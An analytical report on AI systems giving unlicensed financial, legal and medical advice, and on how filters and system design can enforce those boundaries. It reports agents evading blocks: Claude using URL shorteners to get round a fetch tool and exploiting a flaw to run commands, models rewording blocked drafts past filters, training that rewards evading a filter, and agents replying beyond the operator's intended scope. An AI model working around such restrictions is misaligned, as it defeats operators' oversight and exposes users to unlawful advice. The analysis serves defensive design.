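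Drafts for the same request usually resemble one another, so treating them as independent is too simple. Sometimes this similarity makes retries less dangerous. Suppose the filter always misses advice to 10% of subscribers, because of how the model phrases its replies to them, and always catches it for everyone else. Retries then add almost nothing to the share of requests on which advice goes out, which stays at about 9.5%. But the same subscribers receive advice every time they write, and a year of personal recommendations to one person looks much more like an advisory relationship than a single reply does.

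Retries are more dangerous if a block changes what the system writes next. A model told only that the filter rejected its draft may change the wording and keep the recommendation. If the filter misses half of the advice in these revised drafts, the system releases advice on about 70% of requests within three tries, compared with 25% when the drafts are independent. If the system saves its released replies as examples to imitate, a phrasing that got past the filter once can also spread, more slowly, to replies for many other subscribers.

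Checking each draft several times doesn't help much if the checks fail on the same drafts. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems got past at least six of eight AI judges. Suppose a judge wrongly passes the subtlest tenth of advice messages 80% of the time and the rest 2% of the time. A single check misses 9.8% of the advice. A majority vote of three checks still misses 9.1%, because it catches nearly all of the less subtle messages but passes the subtle ones even more often than a single check does.

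Researchers disagree about whether it helps to get the second filter from a different company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, which suggests a different company would help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers, which is closer to what a filter does, and found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one.

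### Training a model to pass

Training can also increase misses. If an operator rewards the model whenever a draft passes the filter, the model can earn the same reward by giving less advice or by giving advice that the filter doesn't detect.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the general pattern. The researchers trained a model on scores from one AI judge and periodically graded it with a stronger judge from another model family. The first judge's scores kept improving, while the stronger judge's rose and then fell. The judges scored answer quality, not compliance with financial law, but a newsletter's filter would be in the same position as the first judge.

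If the filter blocks fewer messages, the model may have stopped giving advice or may have switched to wording the filter misses, and an operator can't tell which from the number of blocks alone. To find out, someone would have to review a new sample of released messages with their full context. The filter's old detection rate won't help, because it was measured on text that the model no longer writes.

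The same pressure exists, more weakly, without training. An operator who tries ten sets of instructions and keeps the one with the fewest blocked outputs may have chosen the one that produces the least advice, or the one whose advice is hardest for the filter to detect.

### Agents that work around a restriction

An agent with tools can do more after a block than rewrite the text. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions its Claude models took on real websites. In some cases, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it got around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages by using URL shorteners, which give a page a second, shorter address. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form.

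The URL-shortener cases seem closest to a newsletter's problem. When Claude couldn't get what it wanted from the tool in the ordinary way, it found another way to use the tool instead of stopping. Similarly, if the filter blocked an agent's reply, the agent could send it through another channel the filter doesn't cover.

Anthropic says the impact was minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic did not say how many cases there were or in what share of runs they occurred. The report is therefore evidence that agents sometimes work around blocks, but it doesn't establish how often. None of its four categories concerns financial advice. Still, Anthropic could not rely on its own models to stop whenever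 they were blocked, so an operator cannot safely assume that a blocked agent always will.

### Decisions about timing, memory and replies

An agent can also move a message into a different legal category without working around anything, and without changing a word of the text.

Suppose the operator tells the agent to publish whenever it has something useful to say. The agent has prepared an article on a retailer for Monday, but the retailer's shares fall 15% one morning and the agent sends the article out immediately. The filter has already passed the article, but a court that read *Lowe* strictly could treat it as a bulletin timed to market activity.

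AI systems may be particularly likely to write at such moments. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026) collected daily stock recommendations from several language models and found that the models chose stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies received. They didn't study when a model would choose to publish, but a system that picks stocks this way will probably write about companies while they are in the news.

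Memory can have a similar effect. An agent trying to make the newsletter more useful might keep notes on its readers. In March it records that one of them is 57 and holds only cash. In June it sends her an old article about moving from cash into funds. Every subscriber can find the same text in the archive, but the agent sent it to her because of her circumstances. FINRA's predecessor warned about a similar practice, in which brokers mine customer data to decide who should receive a suggestion.

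The agent's decision to reply matters most. Suppose the operator gives the agent an inbox to handle cancellations and billing. A subscriber writes to ask whether she should put an inheritance into the fund that Monday's issue praised, and the agent replies by pasting in the relevant paragraph. An output-only filter that passed the paragraph on Monday will pass it again, so the newsletter now gives personal replies, which the operator never decided to offer.

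### AI in real financial services

People already use AI for parts of what the imaginary newsletter does. Small (2026), in *People Are Using AI Agents to Manage Their Investments*, reports that agents are managing real money. The US broker Robinhood also has AI agents, though Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (2026) is sceptical about the results. Insider Monkey, which publishes investment newsletters, lists ten stocks picked by Claude in its *Claude Stock Portfolio* and reviews their performance six months later.

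The law would probably treat these cases differently. Robinhood is a registered broker, so the rules on brokers' recommendations already apply to it. Anyone can read Insider Monkey's article, so it is more like Lowe's newsletters than his telephone hotline, even though a machine chose the stocks. Someone who sets up an agent to trade only her own account is hardly in the business of advising others, although the company that supplies the agent might be.

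It is unclear how most such services describe their own legal status. No documented case seems to combine all the features of the newsletter example, which has no licence or human review, publishes issues for the general public, and gives subscribers personal answers about their savings. The closest precedents still involve human publishers such as Lowe and Weiss Research.

The quality of the advice also matters, because a single system can repeat the same weakness across thousands of messages. The portfolios that Carlin and colleagues collected were undiversified and favoured large companies whose shares had recently risen, and they did not appear to earn statistically significant abnormal returns. If the advice that a newsletter's filter missed followed this pattern, many subscribers could receive private recommendations for the same few popular stocks.

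### Capping retries and sending blocks to a person

An operator can avoid most of the retry problem by allowing only one try per request. In the example, this reduces the share of personal requests that receive advice from 66% to 9.5%. The system can log every block and pass the request to a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar arrangement for the company's own tests. When a classifier flags an attempt to probe or escape the test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A newsletter could copy this fairly easily, since a subscriber can usually wait a day for an answer.

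This does nothing about the 4,750 messages in the example that pass on the first try, which never reach the person who handles blocks. To find them, someone has to review released messages as well, and should start with replies to individuals. About two in three of the replies released to these personal requests are advice, compared with one in 200 across everything the system publishes.

Human review could also take considerable work. Out of a million jobs, the filter would block 61,800 on the first try, including 19,000 lawful articles. At two minutes each, reviewing all 61,800 would take one full-time employee about a year. The employee can't simply send the subscriber what the filter blocked, because the business still has no licence. The right answer will often be a short refusal, which the operator can write once and send without involving the model.

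The operator should apply the cap to all attempts at the same question for the same subscriber, and count them with software that the agent cannot change. A subscriber who gets no reply may well ask again, and three requests with one try each carry the same 25% risk as one request with three tries. A count kept for each task would also restart if the agent opened a new task for each blocked reply.

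## Do legal and medical advice raise the same problem?

Legal and medical advice raise mostly the same problem. As in finance, words that anyone may print in a book can require a licence when given to one person as the answer to her own problem. But both fields also have rules against pretending to be licensed, which a filter can enforce more easily because a false claim to be a lawyer usually appears in the chatbot's wording. In May 2026, New York legislators rewrote a chatbot bill to target such false claims instead of advice.

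### A book of wills

In 1965 Norman Dacey, an estate planner, compiled *How to Avoid Probate!*, a guide to keeping an inheritance out of the courts. It had about 55 pages of text and 310 pages of forms for trusts and wills, and sold about 600,000 copies. The New York County Lawyers' Association took him to court, and a judge found that he was practising law without a licence and fined him $250. A state appeals court upheld the finding.

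One appeals judge, Harold Stevens, dissented in *New York County Lawyers' Ass'n v. Dacey*, writing that the essential part of legal practice is "the representation and the advising of a particular person in a particular situation". Dacey sold his book to the public and had no personal contact with readers, so at most he gave general advice on common problems. New York's highest court reversed the decision and adopted the dissent, as the judges recounted in *State v. Winder*, a later case about a do-it-yourself divorce kit.

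Dacey had already lost a similar case in Connecticut. He had met customers there, given them a 30-page booklet about his "Dacey Trust" and supervised them as they filled in the blanks. He also earned a 6% commission when they bought shares in a particular fund. The Connecticut court held that he was practising law because he prepared wills and trusts for individual customers and advised them that these suited their circumstances. Some of the Connecticut forms differed a little from those in the book, but the important difference was that Dacey dealt with customers in person. A filter that checked only the forms would have had little basis for distinguishing the two cases.

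Stevens also objected that the order against the publisher and booksellers did not clearly define the forbidden material. They would have to judge every book they sold and would "act at their peril" if they judged wrongly. An AI system's operator is in much the same position when a law forbids advice without defining it precisely, but has to judge each message in a fraction of a second.

### Software that fills in the form

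A form-filling program is harder to classify than a book, because it produces a document for one user. The Texas committee that polices unlicensed legal practice sued the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program in which a Harvard law professor appeared on screen and guided users through the steps. In January 1999, a federal judge ruled for the committee. Texas law treated work that required a lawyer's skill or knowledge as the practice of law, and listed drafting a will as an example.

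The Texas legislature changed the law while the publisher's appeal was pending. Under the amendment, selling software is not the practice of law if the product clearly and conspicuously states that it is no substitute for an attorney's advice. The Fifth Circuit then vacated the injunction. The exemption also covers books, forms and websites, according to TexasLawHelp's *Limits on Non-Lawyer Help in Court Cases*.

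In Texas, a disclaimer can change the legal status of a product, which Westpac's disclaimer failed to do for its telephone calls in Australia. A lexical filter could ensure that every page carried the required sentence. Whether the exemption covers a chatbot is less certain. A chatbot is computer software in the ordinary sense, but the legislature was thinking of products with a fixed set of questions and forms. A court might decide that a system which discusses a user's lawsuit with her for months is providing a service.

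### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A federal court in Chicago may soon have to consider this question for ChatGPT. Nippon Life (2026) filed a complaint on 4 March 2026 accusing OpenAI of practising law without a licence, interfering with a contract and abusing the legal process. The insurer had settled Graciela Dela Torre's disability claim in January 2024, with a release that barred her from suing over it again. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her the release prevented it.

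Dela Torre allegedly uploaded her lawyer's correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT said he had, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026). She fired her lawyers and used the chatbot to write a motion to reopen her case. Nippon Life says that more than 60 filings followed, including one with an invented citation.

In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, as RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reported. It added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool. Nippon Life replied that OpenAI is responsible for the tool it made. When Kalish wrote on 9 October 2026, both sides had filed their arguments and the motion was still pending.

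Kalish thinks the case would be easy if a friend without a licence had given Dela Torre the same help. The law lets people represent themselves, but this exception doesn't cover their helpers. Illinois courts also define legal practice broadly enough to include "all advice to clients" on legal matters. But the statute Nippon Life relies on concerns a "person" who practises without a licence. According to Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*, the core question is whether suing OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot, is enough to satisfy that wording. A 1917 Illinois statute that forbids corporations to provide legal services seems a better fit, but Nippon Life did not include it in the complaint. The court could therefore dismiss the claim without deciding where legal information ends and advice begins.

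The alleged conversation includes the reply "Yes, he gaslit you" and a motion to reopen. The reply has no legal vocabulary. If it is legal advice, that is because of the lawyer's letter the user had uploaded, which an output-only filter would not receive. The motion is much easier to recognise, since a court filing usually begins with the name of the court, the parties and a case number. But a licensed lawyer could ask for the same motion and lawfully file it for a client, so identifying the document would not establish whether anyone had practised law unlawfully.

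Software that recognised a draft court filing would still be useful, because it could at least tell the user to check with a lawyer whether an earlier settlement prevents the filing. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* points out that Dela Torre did not know she had crossed a threshold and that ChatGPT had no mechanism to tell her. However, her own lawyer had already told her that her settlement prevented the filing.

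### New York rewrites its chatbot bill

The New York bill began as a broad rule based on function. An early text, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), forbade a chatbot to give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave it. It covered law, medicine, psychology, engineering and several other professions, but not investment advice. Anyone harmed could sue the business that ran the chatbot, and the business could not avoid liability by telling users they were talking to a machine.

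In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, described it as a rule about chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, but its operative clause did not require impersonation. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argued that courts would have to guess where lawful information ended. In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), a committee of lawyers supported the bill but warned that its breadth could make compliance uncertain and discourage legitimate uses of AI. The committee preferred separate rules for each profession, starting where the risks to health, safety or rights were greatest.

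In May 2026 legislators replaced the clause. The New York State Assembly's amended text forbids an operator to knowingly let a chatbot "impersonate an actual or fictitious practitioner" in a way that would be unlawful for a person. A notice still doesn't protect the operator. Only the attorney general can enforce the ban, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Suppose a tenant asks how to recover her deposit. One chatbot replies, "Your landlord had 14 days to return it. Send him this letter." Another replies, "As a licensed New York attorney, I advise you to send him this letter." The early text might have covered both replies, but the amended text plainly targets the second. A classifier could learn to detect claims of being a licensed attorney without knowing anything about the tenant.

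A filter that blocks claims like "I'm a lawyer" would still make some mistakes, because the line may belong to a screenplay or to a biography that a real lawyer asked the chatbot to polish. An exchange-level filter could recognise most of these cases from the request. A claim can also appear outside the message, for example if the operator names the chatbot "Dr Bell" and shows a photograph of someone in a white coat. The bill doesn't define "impersonate", so a court would have to decide whether "in my twenty years of practice" counts as impersonation.

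The amended bill would also give a filter some direct legal value, because an operator would not be liable if the impersonation happened because a user intentionally got around its terms of service or safeguards. Even an imperfect filter could therefore help the operator's defence when a user deliberately bypassed it, but not when a user received a false claim without trying to.

Neither version became law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that the Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, the day the legislature adjourned. Bills that had not passed both houses by then must start again under new numbers, according to the *2026 Health/Mental Hygiene End of Session Bill Summary* (2026) from NYSAFP, the state's association of family doctors.

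New York did pass a different chatbot law, which prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The version legislators passed targeted unsupervised therapy, among other things, according to City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026). A filter can look for conversations that resemble therapy, but enforcing the law also requires the user's age, which the conversation may not reveal.

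### Medical software and intended use

In the US, states license the people who practise medicine, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical products, including some software. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA can infer that intention from the product's labels, advertisements and design, and from the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

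The same answer about a mole can therefore come from a medical device or from an ordinary program. A company states a medical purpose when it advertises its chatbot as a way to detect skin cancer, but not when it sells a general writing assistant. The UK's financial regulator similarly distinguishes general chatbots from tools built to give financial advice. A filter that reads only individual replies can't make these distinctions, because they depend on how the product is marketed and designed.

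In 2016 Congress excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a device. The software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

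The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. The 2022 version had treated software as outside the exclusion if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new version, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

A filter could partly check the fourth condition by blocking any recommendation that came without reasons or sources. The third condition depends on who is reading. A doctor and a patient could both read the same sentence, "The guideline recommends starting with this drug," but the exclusion covers only software for professionals. The maker of software for patients can't use this exclusion, although the FDA would still have to show a medical purpose for the software to count as a device.

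The state rules on practising medicine are closer to the investment cases. The parents of a woman with epilepsy have sued OpenAI in California over her death. They allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine when it designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A hospital protocol could contain the same doses and dates, but a doctor would have chosen them for a patient whose history she knew.

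### Illinois and AI therapy

Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids any business to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling, and for some supporting tasks. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate therapeutically with clients, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts.

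Under the approval requirement, an AI-written plan is unlawful if the client receives it directly, but the same plan, word for word, can be lawful if a therapist has read and approved it. No classifier could detect the approval from the plan's wording, but ordinary software could check for a record of it before releasing the plan.

The law also exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and do not purport to offer therapy, much as New York's courts protected Dacey's book. A page of breathing exercises for panic attacks would normally qualify. The exemption is much harder to claim if an app that calls itself a therapist sends the same page to a user who has just described her panic attacks. The law's effect on general-purpose chatbots is less clear, because people use them for emotional support even when their makers don't offer therapy.

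Other states have added rules about what AI providers and products may claim. Nevada's 2025 law forbids AI providers to represent, even implicitly, that their systems can provide professional mental health care. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that falsely suggest a health care licence. Filters can catch a fair number of these claims, especially explicit titles. But Nevada's law also has a rule about function. It covers systems programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it, so an operator could remove every false title and still break this rule.

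### What AI companies forbid

OpenAI's usage policy of 29 October 2025 prohibits "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Applying this rule raises the same problem as applying the law, because a reviewer has to decide whether the advice is tailored and whether the law requires a licence to give it, and then find out whether a licensed professional took part.

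Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT's terms did not prohibit legal advice before that date. OpenAI's earlier rules for businesses building products on its models already required a qualified professional to review tailored legal, medical or financial advice, so the change was smaller than the allegation suggests. A usage policy governs what users may do, but the model can still write the advice when asked.

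Anthropic's policy, as updated in September 2025, lists high-risk fields, including law, health care and finance, rather than defining licensed advice. A business that uses Anthropic's models to advise consumers in those fields must disclose that it uses AI and have a qualified professional review the output before consumers see it. The business can apply this rule by subject, which software can recognise more easily than advice, but it has to pay for the reviewer. An autonomous generator would need a professional to review any personal advice it sent to consumers in these fields, so it could not be autonomous for those messages.

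Google's 2024 policy prohibits misleading claims of expertise in areas such as health, finance and law when the aim is to deceive. A filter can detect claims of expertise, but not the intention behind them. Of the three companies' rules, Google's is the closest to New York's amended bill, and it does not prohibit honest but unlicensed advice.

### How often do models add medical warnings?

In *A systematic analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou measured how often models warn that they are not doctors. They gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, then searched the outputs for disclaimer phrases. The share of language models' answers to the questions that contained a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For models that interpret images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023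 to 1.05% in 2025.

The researchers' method was essentially a lexical filter, so it could have missed warnings in unusual wording, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall. The models tested in 2025 are also no longer current. Still, an operator that has to give a warning should add it with separate software rather than rely on the model to write it.

The study did not measure how often the models gave individual medical advice. A model could attach a warning to every answer and still tell each patient which drug to take, or it could omit all warnings and give only general information. Measuring advice would require doctors and lawyers to label answers in light of the user's question and circumstances.

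### The three fields compared

Wrongly blocking medical text can also do more harm than wrongly blocking financial text. A reader who loses an article on index funds misses some commentary, but a reader who never sees "Go to an emergency department now" because the filter treated it as personal medical advice could die. A medical filter therefore needs exceptions for emergencies, and the operator can't simply block every doubtful case.

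| Field | What triggers the rule | What a text filter can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment advice | Advising others about securities for pay as a business, outside the publisher's exclusion | Names of securities, explicit recommendations, some personal details | Whether the item is open to all readers, what data shaped it, who controls the money |
| Law | Advising or acting for a particular person; falsely claiming to be a lawyer | Claims to be a lawyer, court filings, required disclaimers | Whether the user is a lawyer, what she has already signed, help given outside the conversation |
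| Medicine and therapy | Treating a patient without a licence; selling software for a medical purpose; falsely claiming a licence | Claims to be a doctor or therapist, drug names and doses, missing reasons or warnings | The product's marketing, whether a patient or a doctor is reading, whether a professional approved the text |

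## Which parts of the boundary can be enforced by system design?

An operator can guarantee several of the facts that matter most to a US court without inspecting the newsletter's text. If the program that writes the issues never receives a subscriber's details, those details cannot shape the text. The operator can also send everyone the same issue on a fixed schedule, offer no private replies and block the system's access to brokerage accounts. But these controls don't ensure that the articles are honest, and in Australia they may not stop a message from being personal advice.

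### Noninterference

The guarantee about subscribers' details is an example of noninterference, the property that changing a given input cannot change the output. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined it for multi-user systems. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group sees.

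Their definition compares two histories of the same system. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees afterwards. Group G does not interfere with a second group if, for every sequence w and every user u in the second group,

out(w, u) = out(w with G's commands removed, u)

Suppose the members of group G can create, edit and delete a certain file, but must not interfere with Anna. If the file didn't exist at the start, the system must always report to Anna that it doesn't exist, whatever G's members have done since.

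For the newsletter, let p be the public material the system works from, such as news and company filings, and let d be everything the service knows about a subscriber, including her age, holdings, emails and clicks. The system has the property if, for any two records d and d′,

output(p, d) = output(p, d′)

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when the record stays the same. The requirement then becomes that every possible text is equally likely under both records:

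P(text | p, d) = P(text | p, d′)

No filter can check this property by reading a message, because it depends on what the system would have written for somebody else. The operator can establish it from how the system works. If d never reaches the writing program, directly or indirectly, d has no effect on the text.

US commodities law already uses a similar idea. In *Taucher* and an Illinois case, *Commodity Trend Service v. CFTC*, "All of the information provided to each client was identical," according to a CFTC notice in the Federal Register (1999). The exemption that followed does not cover advice "based on, or tailored to, the financial positions of particular clients", according to the Federal Register (2007). A system with noninterference cannot give such advice. The publishers gave some of their advice in recorded telephone messages, which are unlike a personal consultation because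 every caller hears the same recording.

### A newsletter that cannot tailor its text

The operator could split the newsletter between two programs, a writer and a mailer. The writer can read news, filings and past issues, but not the subscriber list. It runs automatically early every Monday and saves one file. The mailer is ordinary software with no language model. It holds the subscribers' addresses and sends the file to all of them at eight o'clock. The writer has no command for publishing early, choosing recipients or producing a second version. Neither program can log in to a brokerage account. Anyone who replies to an issue gets the same automatic notice, with a link to the billing page.

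This follows the old security principle of least privilege, which limits a program's authority to what its task needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys recent ways of applying it to AI agents. Some systems check each tool call the agent makes. Others confine the whole process or intercept its web requests, which covers routes that checks on tool calls can miss. A newsletter needs one of these broader controls if its writer can run code. Removing the "look up subscriber" tool does little good if the agent can still connect to the database over the network, and a model may find such a route, as Anthropic's agents have shown.

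Subscriber data can also reach the writer indirectly. The operator might give it a report on which articles people clicked, or let it learn from past correspondence. Memory is another route because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, a stored result can outlast the agent's access to its source. If the agent made notes on subscribers in March and the operator closed the database in June, the notes would remain unless somebody deleted them.

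Complete noninterference is probably stricter than US law requires. A newspaper columnist can write about bonds because many readers have asked about them, and nobody would call the column personal advice for that reason. But complete noninterference would keep the columnist from seeing even a count of readers' questions. An operator could relax the rule by letting an employee choose topics from a monthly summary of questions and record each choice.

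No financial publisher appears to have described a newsletter built this way. The commodities publishers achieved a similar effect through their business model, but they had no AI agent to restrain.

### The swap test

The operator can test the design by changing a subscriber's record and checking whether anything else changes:

1. Save everything that went into one issue, including the news, the instructions, the version of the model and the setting that controls its random choices.
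2. Run the system with the record of the 57-year-old subscriber who has all her savings in cash.
3. Replace her record with that of a 24-year-old who holds a single technology share, and run the system again.
4. Compare the texts, the links, the recipients and the time of sending.

If the runs differ and nothing else has changed, the record is affecting the output. The operator should repeat the test with the record deleted, and with an email in the inbox that asks for advice.

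Some companies that host models don't let customers reproduce an output exactly. In that case, the operator can run the system many times with each record and compare the results. Suppose 80 of 200 drafts mention bond funds when the system runs with the older woman's record, but only 40 of 200 do with the younger man's. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large, so the record is almost certainly reaching the writer.

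Unlike a test of a classifier, this test doesn't require a lawyer to label messages, because any changed sentence violates the design, whether or not it amounts to advice.

However, passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the data affects the text for only one subscriber in 1,000, swapping the records of 100 randomly chosen subscribers has about a 10% chance of revealing the effect. Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations cover both an agent's observed behaviour and the unauthorised effects it could still produce. For the newsletter, that means trying to open the subscriber database with the writer's credentials and confirming that the attempt fails.

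### Tracking data inside an agent

An operator may want one agent to write the issues and also handle subscribers' accounts. That agent needs access to the account data, but information-flow control can restrict where the data goes. The software attaches a label to each piece of information and passes the label on to anything the agent derives from it. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist from one query to the next, distinguishes between confidentiality labels, which keep sensitive data from unauthorised recipients, and integrity labels, which keep untrustworthy data from influencing important actions.

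The newsletter could label every subscriber's record "private" and block the mailer from sending private text. Tracing which inputs influenced each part of a language model's output isn't practical, so a system called FIDES combines the labels of everything its planning model has read. After an agent built this way opened one subscriber's email, its later drafts would count as private, even if they were about something else.

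*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a small programming language for agents that tracks labels in this way. It gives a machine-checked proof that every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference. A program can also open a temporary copy of the conversation and discard it afterwards. The newsletter's agent could answer a billing query in such a copy, then return to Monday's article without the query in its context.

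Their paper also shows how tracking can fail. In one example, a program has to keep a customer's bank balance secret. It sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the balance is low. If the balance is high, that step never runs, so a tracker that labels only the steps that run leaves "rich" marked as public. The program can then send an email that reveals the secret. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL, a leading defence for agents, had this weakness.

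In their other example, CaMeL's tracker ran inside an ordinary loop that retried after a block. Whether the tracker blocked an attempt could depend on the secret, so each attempt revealed a little about it, and a program that repeated the process could recover the whole secret. An operator's guarantee therefore has to cover the retry software as well as the agent.

On simulated banking tasks, an agent written in the new language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks that hid malicious instructions in the data. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off. Turning those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. The attacks tried to hijack the agent, so the result doesn't measure how often an agent would give regulated advice.

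Labels can also accumulate until an agent can do hardly anything. *APPA* (2026) addresses this by giving a blocked agent approved ways to continue. In its tests, agents retained 64.2% to 91% of their usefulness, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. That loss of usefulness is considerable for a newsletter whose articles don't need subscriber data. A separate writer is simpler, and the operator doesn't have to trust hundreds of labels.

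### Matching the controls to the law

The table matches each control to the element of US law it supports. The guarantees hold only if the operator has built the system correctly and nobody can change it without being noticed.

| Control | Legal element | Strength of the guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer cannot receive subscriber data | Impersonal content | Strong, if memory, logs and click reports are covered too | Personal advice from the company's staff or other products |
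| The mailer sends one file to the whole list | General circulation | Very strong, since software can compare every copy | Whether anyone can subscribe |
| A clock decides when each issue goes out | Regular circulation | Very strong | Trades that the owner makes around the publication date |
| Nobody can get a reply about investments | No individual interactions | Strong for the channels the operator controls | Calls and private messages from staff |
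| The system has no access to brokers | No authority over readers' money | Strong | Marketing that tells readers to obey every signal, or partners who automate the trades |
| The writer cannot receive the owner's holdings | Disinterested commentary | Weak | The owner's choice of instructions, sources and trades |
| None | Contents not false or misleading | None | The accuracy of every article |

A fixed publication schedule may be unnecessary if other courts follow Marrero in allowing publication in response to breaking news. He noted in a footnote that some of Seeking Alpha's services might satisfy even a strict rule, because the site emailed portfolio summaries and reviewed its ratings every day. The newsletter could similarly publish at a fixed time each weekday, which would strengthen its legal position with very little loss of timeliness.

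### Why design cannot make a publication honest

A newsletter's owner can use it for scalping even if it passes every noninterference test. The owner might buy shares in a small mining company on Friday and tell the writer to cover promising miners. Monday's enthusiastic article then uses nobody's personal data and goes out on time. The fixed schedule even helps the owner, because it shows when the price is likely to rise.

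If the model can't see the owner's portfolio, it can't promote a share because the owner holds it. But the owner still controls the standing instructions and the list of sources, and could introduce bias through either. The operator could forbid its staff to trade the shares it covers and have an outside accountant check their brokerage statements. That would be sensible, but it depends on staff disclosing all their accounts, which software can't guarantee.

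Uniformity doesn't help with accuracy either. If the model generates a false profit figure, the mailer sends it to every subscriber. An operator who wants a genuine publication also needs fact-checking and perhaps an editor.

### When a reader expects personal advice

Australian law creates a different problem, because advice can be personal if the provider has considered the client's circumstances or if a reasonable person might expect it to have done so. In the Westpac case, the High Court of Australia read "considered" as "took account of" and rejected the bank's argument that the word required active evaluation. Noninterference fits the first part of the definition well, because the system can hardly have taken account of a subscriber's record that has no effect on the text.

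It doesn't help with the second part, which decided the case against Westpac. Both sides agreed in the High Court that the test was whether a member might expect that Westpac had actually considered her circumstances, rather than that it should have.

A newsletter might answer every question about investing with the same paragraph, which recommends a 60/40 mix. The 57-year-old subscriber describes her savings, asks what to do and receives the paragraph a minute later. The answer would be the same if her record or question were different, so the system passes the swap test. But she can't know that, and she may reasonably think the answer takes account of what she just wrote. As Westpac found, it wouldn't help the operator that the paragraph suits most people.

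An operator can make this expectation less reasonable by not asking new subscribers for their age, income or goals, and by not advertising the service as "your personal analyst". It could also survey subscribers about whether they think the issues reflect their circumstances. These steps are less certain than locking a database, because a court would decide what a reasonable person might expect.

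### Preferences and personal feeds

Many subscribers want some personalisation, such as alerts about companies they own. Strict noninterference rules this out, because subscribers who own mining shares would get different messages from those who own bank shares. Marrero nevertheless held that Seeking Alpha's alerts were impersonal, because they only filtered material that any subscriber could find.

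A weaker form of noninterference fits his reasoning. Let C be the catalogue of everything the service publishes, and let S(d) be the items that a subscriber with record d receives. The system must satisfy two conditions:

- Changing d does not change C.
- Every item in S(d) is in C, word for word, and every subscriber can get it.

The swap test then has to compare the whole catalogue before and after the change. A subscriber's holdings may determine which alerts she sees, but not which alerts exist or how the system phrases them. A model that adds "this matters for you because you retire soon" would fail the test.

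This property has a loophole because an operator can make the catalogue enormous. With 50 ages, ten levels of savings and five attitudes to risk, an operator could have a model write 2,500 retirement articles in advance and publish them all. The 57-year-old would enter her details and receive the article for cautious people of 57 with $200,000. Anyone else could look it up, and its text would not depend on her record. But the service would work just like a robo-adviser's questionnaire, and a court could reasonably treat it as one. *Lingley* doesn't settle this question, because Seeking Alpha's ratings were about companies, not types of investor.

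It may also matter who selects the content. Marrero described features that let "the subscriber" filter content. If an AI system instead infers from her clicks that she is nervous about retirement and puts an article on bond funds at the top of her feed, the operator has made the choice for her. The FCA and FINRA's predecessor have both treated selection as a possible form of advice.

A cautious operator would let subscribers filter articles by company or subject, but not sort articles by their age, wealth or inferred need. It could also require each article to interest a large audience, perhaps at least 1,000 subscribers. No court has set such a number, but a minimum would stop the system from writing a nominally public article that is useful to only one person.

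### Filters on the remaining channels

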